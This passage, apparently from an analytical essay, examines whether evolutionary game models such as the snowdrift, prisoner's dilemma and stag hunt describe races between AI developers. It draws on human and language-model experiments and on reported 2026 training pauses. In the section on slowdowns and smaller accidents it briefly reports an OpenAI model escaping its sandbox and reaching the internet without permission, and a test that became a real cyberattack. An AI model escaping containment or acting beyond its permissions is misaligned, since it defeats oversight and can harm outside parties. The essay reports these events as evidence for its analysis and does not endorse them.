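Han and colleagues use the rare-mutation shortcut, so their calculation cannot show a mix of safe and unsafe teams. In the 60 per cent example, if teams can only be always safe or always unsafe, their method predicts that the population is entirely safe 56 per cent of the time at a selection strength of 0.1 and 92 per cent of the time at a strength of 1. At both strengths, safe and unsafe teams in a population of 100 have equal average payoffs when about 61 teams are safe. The 56 per cent figure is close to that mix by coincidence.

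The conditional strategy raises a different problem. Han and colleagues define the setback risk as proportional to how often a team plays unsafe. Against an unsafe rival, a conditional team plays unsafe in nearly every round of a long race, but the payoff matrix doesn't reduce the conditional team's earnings for setbacks. In the worked case, the conditional team would earn about 1.82 per round while its rival earned 1.18 for almost the same behaviour, and the conditional strategy could invade the mix of safe and unsafe teams. If the conditional team faced the same setback risk as its rival, it would also earn about 1.18 and the strategy could not invade. The good results for conditional safety in long races therefore depend partly on this omission, though it makes no difference when the prize dominates.

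### Races on unequal networks

In the original model, any team may compete with any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) keeps the payoffs, drops the conditional strategy, and places the teams on networks where each competes with its neighbours and copies them. On a square grid, where every team has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. On scale-free networks of 1,000 teams, where a few hubs have many links and most teams have few, much less unsafe play survived in the dilemma zone, especially when a team's neighbours were often linked to each other.

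Hubs account for the network's benefit because a team's success is the sum of its payoffs from all its races. In the short race with a setback risk of 50 per cent and B/W = 100, two safe teams earn about 50 each, while a racer earns about 75 against a safe rival. A safe hub with 20 safe neighbours therefore collects about 1,000 in total. A racer with two safe neighbours collects only about 150, so it copies the hub even though racing yields more in every contest. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's total by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the network almost disappeared.

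They also made some of the best-connected teams, the hubs, permanently safe. In the short race's dilemma zone, this sharply reduced unsafe play among the other teams. In a long race, converting only the largest hub, one team in 1,000, was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even where the model's payoffs favour racing. In a population without a network, converting 10 per cent of teams had very little effect.

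These results would apply to AI only if some developers took part in many more contests than others and rivals judged them by total success. That could describe a large technology company among many start-ups. If six frontier developers all compete with one another, each has five rivals, so none is a hub. The network doesn't change the payoffs of each race, so it can help safety spread without turning the race into a snowdrift game.

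### People in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a short version of the model on people recruited online. Participants played in pairs, each as a company, and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. If both players chose safe development in a round, each earned 1, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The player in front at the end won 100, and tied players split it.

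Only players who won or tied risked a setback, in which they lost everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play safer at 90 per cent than at 60. They added the 10 per cent condition later.

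If every player were either always safe or always unsafe, two safe players would average 59 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one would average 5.4. If P is the maximum risk, an unsafe player would average 121.6(1 − P) against a safe player and 68(1 − P) against another unsafe one. The last column of this table is derived from those averages. The observed rates cover the 338 people in the regressions and exclude the first round.

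| Maximum setback risk | Observed unsafe choices | Outcome with the two fixed strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | Racing takes over |
| 60% | 56% | Tipping point at 68% safe |
| 90% | 56% | Tipping point at 3% safe |

The registered comparison found no significant difference in unsafe play between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Unsafe play was significantly more common at 10 per cent, but that condition ran later and had a different mix of participants. About 69 per cent of them were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent condition. The regressions that include nationality and other characteristics show no significant effect of the risk level from the second round on.

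The 56 per cent of choices that were unsafe is an average over people who behaved very differently from one another and often changed their behaviour during the race. It can't be the stable mix of a snowdrift game between fixed strategies, because no maximum risk gives payoffs with the pattern plus, then minus.

The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In a regression without interactions between the predictors, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe. Some of this association probably reflects differences between pairs. Among players whose own last choice was safe, the odds ratio was 1.9 in the main analysis, but it fell to 1.3 and was no longer significant at the usual level in the registered analysis, which allowed each pair its own overall tendency to play unsafe. Fernández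 Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

The claim in the title has less support. After a round in which both players were safe, players who were further ahead tended to play unsafe less often, but this association was significant only when the regression included the player's first choice. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated association ran in the opposite direction.

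If players respond to each other in this way, a model with two fixed types leaves out much of what happens. Fernández Domingos and Han added two copying strategies, one that starts safe and one that starts unsafe. In their model, a player who always plays safe loses to one who is unsafe once and safe afterwards, because the second player wins by half a step at little risk. At a maximum risk of 90 per cent, the copier that starts safe does best. Against an unsafe rival it stays half a step behind, so it never wins and never risks the setback. This advantage depends on the rule that only winners can suffer setbacks, and it would disappear if a careless developer could have an accident while trailing.

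*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with language models, reports that with strong selection this model predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent unsafe play at the three risk levels. The observed rates are far from these predictions. To fit them better, Fernández Domingos and Han lowered the selection strength from 2 to 0.01 and let players try a random strategy 5 per cent of the time. At that strength, a player has only a 62 per cent chance of copying someone who has earned 50 more. The better fit therefore comes mainly from assuming that payoffs influence behaviour only weakly.

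### Language models in the race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race, each against copies of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It was 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 56 per cent for the human participants.

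Players with similar averages could behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. The human players showed all 11. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close to theirs, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice in nearly every decision at the lowest risk and in almost none at the highest, while GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed with the risk.

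They also ran races with three, four and five players for two of the models. The last two columns, calculated from the rules of the game, show what each player earns per round if all make the same choice.

| Players | Unsafe, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe, GPT-5.4-nano | Round payoff, all safe | Round payoff, all unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

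Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players in either model. This is weak evidence about group size, because the market stays the same while more players share it. When all five players in a race play safe, they lose money in every round, and only the final prize can make up for it. The instructions also get longer as players are added, each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races, and there was no matched two-player condition. The races also don't test the snowdrift prediction, because the payoffs between always safe and always unsafe players lead to universal racing at maximum risks of 10 and 60 per cent and to a tipping point at 90 per cent, for all three group sizes.

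The models may also have been responding to the wording more than to the game. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension separately on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. The stronger models may do much better, but their moves alone do not show whether they understood the race.

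### What would make the race a snowdrift game

Most other recent work addresses different questions. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models AI creators, users and regulators, not developers competing with each other. GT-HarmBench, a set of 2,009 risky scenarios by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), includes games of chicken, but it measures what AI systems choose in them. Across all its games, 15 frontier models took the socially beneficial action 62 per cent of the time. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, argues that AI development need not become an arms race if institutions favour cooperation, for example through shared safety benchmarks, and calls for models built for that purpose. Models of developers who plan ahead, such as *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), do not rely on imitation.

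A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, classifies the race by its payoffs. Two sides can each build superintelligence or pause. If either builds, its system may be misaligned and destroy both sides. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is low, but becomes a stag hunt as the risk rises, meaning each side is content to pause as long as the other does. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the change comes at a risk of 10 per cent.

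The game is never Chicken, because a side that knows its rival will build faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it builds too, and building gives it a chance of winning. The first gain from restraint is therefore always negative, as in the short race of Han and colleagues.

The race becomes a snowdrift game if two assumptions change. First, each system, including the loser's, has its own independent 8 per cent chance of causing the disaster. Second, losing to a rival whose system works is worth 0, the same as if nobody had built one. If winning is worth 1 and disaster −9, the payoffs are 0.20 for racing alone, 0 for mutual restraint, −0.72 for restraint against a racer and −0.96 for mutual racing. These payoffs are in the snowdrift order, and the stable mix has about 54 per cent restrainers. The order stays the same for risks between about 5 and 10 per cent per system.

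The mix would not be safe, since the average pair would still face a disaster risk of about 7 per cent. The mix also depends on how bad losing is. If a rival's victory is as bad for a developer as its own victory is good, no level of risk gives the snowdrift order of payoffs, because the developer has too much to lose by letting a rival race alone.

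## Deciding whether the method suits a handful of AI developers

Even if developers' payoffs were in the snowdrift order, the evolutionary prediction might not hold, because the replicator equation also assumes many players who meet at random, play often, see what others earn and copy those who earn more. These assumptions can be checked against events in the second half of 2026, when two leading AI companies delayed training on safety grounds and the heads of two others endorsed a slower pace.

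### The slowdowns of 2026

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

In August, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold afterwards, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist called for the whole industry to slow down (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

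Six days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the same demand in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), arguing that capabilities should grow slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns a frontier lab, agreed within an hour, Sam Altman of OpenAI within two and a half hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind within nine.

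OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Lotz (2026) reports this in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, along with a delay at Anthropic that Amodei announced on 30 November. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

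### Four labs in one group

Berkowitz counts four leading labs. Adding the main Chinese developers might double or triple that number, which would still be far smaller than the large population the equation describes. For groups of four with a shared cost of half the benefit, the equation predicts that a third of players restrain and that 20 per cent of groups have nobody who restrains. A third of four labs is 1.3, so the prediction can only be an average over many groups.

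The four developers also compete with each other all the time, so the group is the whole population and the large-population formula does not apply. As in the earlier example with six developers, one developer would end up restraining under best response, but none would under imitation because of the spite effect.

Random grouping also assumes that players don't know whom they will face. Frontier labs know their rivals and have a fair idea of who is ahead. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Players who can tell their roles apart tend to specialise, so one might expect the same lab to show restraint every time.

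OpenAI slowed down in August and September, and Anthropic in November. Neither company simply showed restraint. Constantin notes that on the day OpenAI's chief scientist called for a slowdown, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for each day of human work. A few delays by two companies are too little evidence to tell turn-taking from coincidence, but they suggest that "restrainer" and "racer" are poor labels for whole companies.

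### Too few rounds

Evolutionary learning takes time. In the two-driver game with b = 4 and c = 2, suppose a quarter of players show restraint at first, and players copy better earners with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by b. The share showing restraint then reaches one half after about five comparisons per player, and takes longer to approach the stable share of two thirds.

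A lab that reconsidered its training policy four times a year would need more than a year to make five comparisons. Amodei warned in September that a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months, which leaves time for only two to four comparisons. The payoffs would also change in the meantime. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors.

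### What rivals can see and copy

Rivals can see roughly how well a lab is doing. According to 刘, OpenAI's revenue grew to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic reported revenue of more than $11.5 billion. Rivals can use those figures to rank the two companies, but not to tell how much a lab would lose by delaying.

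Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its September pause as a real competitive disadvantage. By contrast, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the 30 November announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. But Amodei announced proposals for legislation at the same time, and the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before. A rival could hardly tell from this evidence whether restraint benefits a developer.

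It can be hard to tell whether a lab is showing restraint. 刘 mentions online commenters who suspected that labs would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. If outsiders can't distinguish restraint from failure, imitators may copy a failure because they mistake it for restraint, or dismiss real restraint as an excuse.

The best evidence for imitation comes from Amodei (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is close to the copying that the replicator equation assumes, with recruits as the payoff. He adds that the effect is stronger when the leading company sets the example, which resembles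 the influence of hubs in the network models.

Amodei has a stake in this account because it justifies Anthropic's decision to build frontier models in the first place. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the effect exists but points out that a safety-minded leader also pushes others to race to superintelligence. Rivals who copy a successful company may copy its speed as well as its safeguards. He also worries that job candidates may cite a practice mainly to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts recruits.

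The September endorsements do not look like imitation of success. Nobody could have observed within nine hours what Anthropic gained by slowing down, and Anthropic had not yet delayed anything. Berkowitz suggests instead that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. If so, the labs were responding to what they expected legislators to do.

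### Unequal costs

The basic model gives every player the same cost and benefit, but AI labs' costs differ. According to 刘, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company with large losses may find that harder to afford than a profitable rival would. But a company with more customers may lose more sales in each week of delay, so it isn't obvious which lab has the higher cost.

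The random mix is a strange forecast when labs' costs differ, because the lab with the higher cost can be the one that restrains more often. Suppose two labs each gain 4 if either restrains, and restraint costs lab A 1 and lab B 3, whether or not the other lab joins in. In the random mix, neither lab prefers restraining to racing or the reverse. For A, this requires B to restrain 75 per cent of the time, since A then gets 3 either way. For B, it requires A to restrain only 25 per cent of the time, even though A's cost is a third of B's.

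Two labs that adapt to each other would move away from a mix of restraint and racing and settle into fixed roles, with one holding back and the other racing, as in the two-population model. A single percentage for "the industry" would not describe this shift or show which lab took which role.

### Foresight and agreements

The replicator equation leaves out planning, because players change course only after a strategy has worked for someone. Anthropic's delay doesn't fit, because Amodei attributes it to a higher standard for future models rather than to anything that had gone wrong. OpenAI's delays fit better, since both followed incidents in which its own models had got out of control. However, OpenAI was learning from its own experience, which in the earlier models can lead to a different mix of strategies than imitation does.

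The labs are also trying to change the game. Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access, common standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. He wrote that the second would involve forms of coordination that are legally difficult without government support. In November he also proposed a law that would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.

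OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers may be far from agreeing on the details. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stresses that pacing AI is hard, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on how to do it is much harder.

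David Sacks, a former Trump official, doubted that the labs were sincere. Berkowitz reports that he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government, and said that otherwise their proposals would look like a bid for regulatory capture, in which rules protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Two months later Anthropic delayed a model on its own. But even a sincere lab may prefer a binding rule to acting alone, because the rule would also stop its rivals from racing. A model that fixes the payoffs in advance leaves out the choice of whether to adopt such a rule, which the labs spent the autumn arguing about.

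### A disaster nobody learns from

Players can learn only from failures they survive. Suppose racing earns a lab 1 more per round than restraint, but any round in which labs race has a 5 per cent chance of a disaster in which each lab loses 100 and the game ends. The expected loss of 5 is much larger than the gain, but racers earn more in every round without a disaster. Imitators therefore keep racing, and the chance of a disaster within 14 rounds is just over 50 per cent.

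The usual equations use average payoffs, from which the modeller has already subtracted the expected loss, so they don't show whether players could learn about that loss from experience. This is reasonable in the model of Han and colleagues, where a setback wipes out one team's earnings and other teams can observe it. But if the disaster strikes everyone, players can take it into account only by thinking ahead. A model that subtracts the loss from payoffs but assumes players have no foresight is therefore inconsistent, unless smaller accidents give them the same information.

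Smaller accidents did happen in 2026. In July, a test of OpenAI's models turned into a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei wrote that no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but that a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could have been catastrophic. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. That would take imagination as well as imitation, because the incident did not harm OpenAI's rivals.

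### How much one restrainer can secure

In the crossroads game, one shoveller clears the road for everyone, but a single AI lab can achieve far less by delaying its work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. The group thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

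Suppose the good is time, a full six-week postponement is worth b to each lab, and a shorter one is worth proportionally less. Three days is about 7 per cent of six weeks, so the gain from restraining alone is 0.07b − c instead of b − c, where c is what the lab loses by delaying. The gain is positive only if c is less than 7 per cent of b.

The rest of the gain sequence depends on what the other labs would add. If each further lab also added three days, and those days were worth less to a lab than what it lost by delaying, every gain would be negative and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. If the delays achieved much only once every lab had joined, the gains would follow the pattern of a stag hunt. Neither game has a stable mix of restraint and racing.

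Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. No single lab can delay those capabilities for either length of time.

Repeated restraint seems to gain more time than a single delay. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland writes that such a wait, if adopted throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day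 wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait adds only about four months, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These estimates measure time, but the main purpose of Anthropic's six-week delay was to improve security and alignment. Yicai reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. If that work produces a method that other labs can use, one restrainer may provide much more than three days' worth of safety, but fixing Anthropic's internal systems mostly protects its own models. Whether the delay counts as a snowdrift contribution, a token gesture or a private investment therefore depends on which good the modeller has in mind.

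### The case for selection without foresight

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether evolutionary reasoning suits firms. Armen Alchian gave the classic defence in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that managers facing real uncertainty cannot know which decision will maximise profit, so economists should not explain outcomes by assuming that they do. Firms that make a profit survive, whether through skill or luck, and others imitate them. An economist can then predict which kinds of firm will be common without knowing what any manager intended.

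By this argument, what Amodei or Altman believes about safety matters little, because labs that slow down will become rare if customers and investors abandon them. OpenAI faced at least a hint of this pressure in August, when, according to 刘, investors were disappointed that its revenue was growing so much more slowly than Anthropic's.

Selection by profit works only if firms that lose money fail. OpenAI lost $12.3 billion from operations in three months and kept developing frontier models, presumably because its investors expected profits later. Its survival depends on investors' forecasts, which Alchian's argument was meant to avoid relying on. With four leading labs, a single bankruptcy or bad decision could also change the outcome more than any systematic difference between restraint and racing.

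In *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952), Edith Penrose objected to the whole approach. She argued that firms have nothing like genes to fix their behaviour, and that the people who run them have purposes and can deliberately change their environment. Alchian replied the following year that his argument didn't depend on the biological comparison, which only illustrated it.

Treating evolution as learning answers part of Penrose's objection, because imitation doesn't require genes and people can imitate on purpose. Her other point is harder to answer. Frontier labs can ask for a law that binds all of them, as several did in 2026, but yeast cells can't make each other produce sugar.

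The method is more likely to suit companies further from the frontier. Thousands of companies build products on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. These companies face different competitors in different markets, update their products often, and can survive most of their failures. If several of them rely on the same flawed model, and whichever company repairs it for everyone bears the full cost, they face a volunteer's dilemma. The flaw should then be more likely to go unrepaired when more companies use the model. Researchers could test this by comparing models that few companies use with models that many use.

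The sign test still comes first. Open-weight developers and the companies that deploy their models may play a snowdrift game over repairs, because one company can repair a shared model for everyone. They may play a very different game over misuse, because one careless company can be enough to let a criminal misuse the model.

### A leader that pauses and a follower that races

Models with forward-looking players can also divide them into restrainers and racers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each continuously choose a development speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold rises by itself at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks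 at a lower rate β with its rival's.

In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, but it then pauses or slows to the threshold's speed so that its rival can draw level. If the two firms are not too far above the threshold at that point, both wait for the threshold to catch up and then advance with it.

Whether firms behave like this depends on the effective hazard, a constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same as the actual, changing risk does. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

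- Below (1 − g)(α − β), universal racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie at the threshold is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both profiles are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The leader starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. If it slows to the speed of the threshold, its rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The next table extends the example to three levels of risk and gives the leader's total payoff as a multiple of its initial rate of profit.

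| Effective hazard | Leader races, rival races | Leader slows, rival races on after catching up | Leader slows, both pace after catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.389 | 0.370 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.340 | 0.370 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.322 | 0.370 |

At a hazard of 0.3, the leader does best by racing. At 0.9, slowing down is better only if the rival will also slow down later, so the leader's choice depends on what it expects the rival to do. At 1.2, slowing down is better even if the rival never stops racing, so this case resembles a snowdrift game. But a developer gets this benefit only while it leads. Once the rival passes it, the rival determines the risk, and the former leader can no longer reduce that risk by slowing down.

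An evolutionary version of the same game would not produce the pacing outcome at the middle level of risk. Suppose two firms start tied at the threshold, the risk above it is constant at 0.9, and each firm can only pace forever or race forever. Two pacers get 0.400 each, and two racers get 0.345 each. When a racer meets a pacer, the racer gets 0.417 and the pacer gets 0.256. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so racing would take over. No level of constant risk gives a stable mix of these two strategies, because pacing forever against a racer never reduces the risk. Firms that look ahead can still pace at 0.9, since each knows that if it started racing, the other would too.

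The threat works only if rivals find out in time. Fudenberg and Koh also consider labs that can hide new capabilities for a fixed period before deploying them. With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, their condition for permanent pacing allows this period to be up to about 0.61 units of time, long enough for a racing firm to multiply its profit by 3.4 if its rival stood still. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to about 0.09, long enough to increase profit by 19 per cent. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help because they could see internal models before rivals or customers did.

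Amodei reasons much like the leader in this model. In his September essay, quoted by Berkowitz, he writes that the US lead over authoritarian countries limits how much companies in democracies can slow down. A six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead, but a much larger share of the lead between US labs only a few months apart.

The model is simpler than the situation he describes. It has two firms and takes safety progress as given, so neither firm can pay to speed it up. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain. A lab that uses its delay to improve safety might therefore also give its rivals a reason to slow down, but the model doesn't include that choice.

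### A front-runner that pauses for good

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more lasting division in a model of two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Each state either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to maximise safety. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about what superintelligence would require, and the harm from losing control of it.

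They describe four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, losing control would be so harmful that both states pause. In Preemption, which is most likely when the states are nearly level, both race. In Trust, each would pause if it could rely on the other to do the same. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win even if it pauses. The laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking and values that chance more than it fears a catastrophe.

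If Amodei's estimate of the gaps is right, US labs are closer to Preemption with each other than with their Chinese rivals. Berkowitz found no comparable call for restraint in China that September, which would be consistent with Subversion but also with Chinese developers assessing the danger differently. Roussel and colleagues argue that states act on the cost they perceive, and cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that this cost is rising. If it rises for the laggard too, the division disappears and both sides pause.

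An observer who counts restrainers and racers might mistake any of these divisions for an evolutionary mix. They differ in who restrains and for how long:

| | Evolutionary mix | Fudenberg and Koh | Roussel and colleagues, Subversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who restrains | Any player | The more capable firm | The more capable state |
| Why the other races | Racing pays more when enough others restrain | It wants to catch up | It has a chance to overtake |
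| Earnings | Equal on average | Higher for the leader until the rival catches up | Generally unequal |
| How long the division lasts | Indefinitely in a large population | Until the follower catches up | As long as the capability gap and perceived costs allow |

The models' predictions would differ if a Chinese developer caught up with the leading US labs. In an evolutionary model with a mix of restraint and racing, roughly the same share of developers would keep restraining themselves unless catching up also changed the payoffs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader and follower would either both slow down or both race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a front-runner that had been willing to pause with a comfortable lead would probably start racing, unless it feared losing control of superintelligence more than losing the race.
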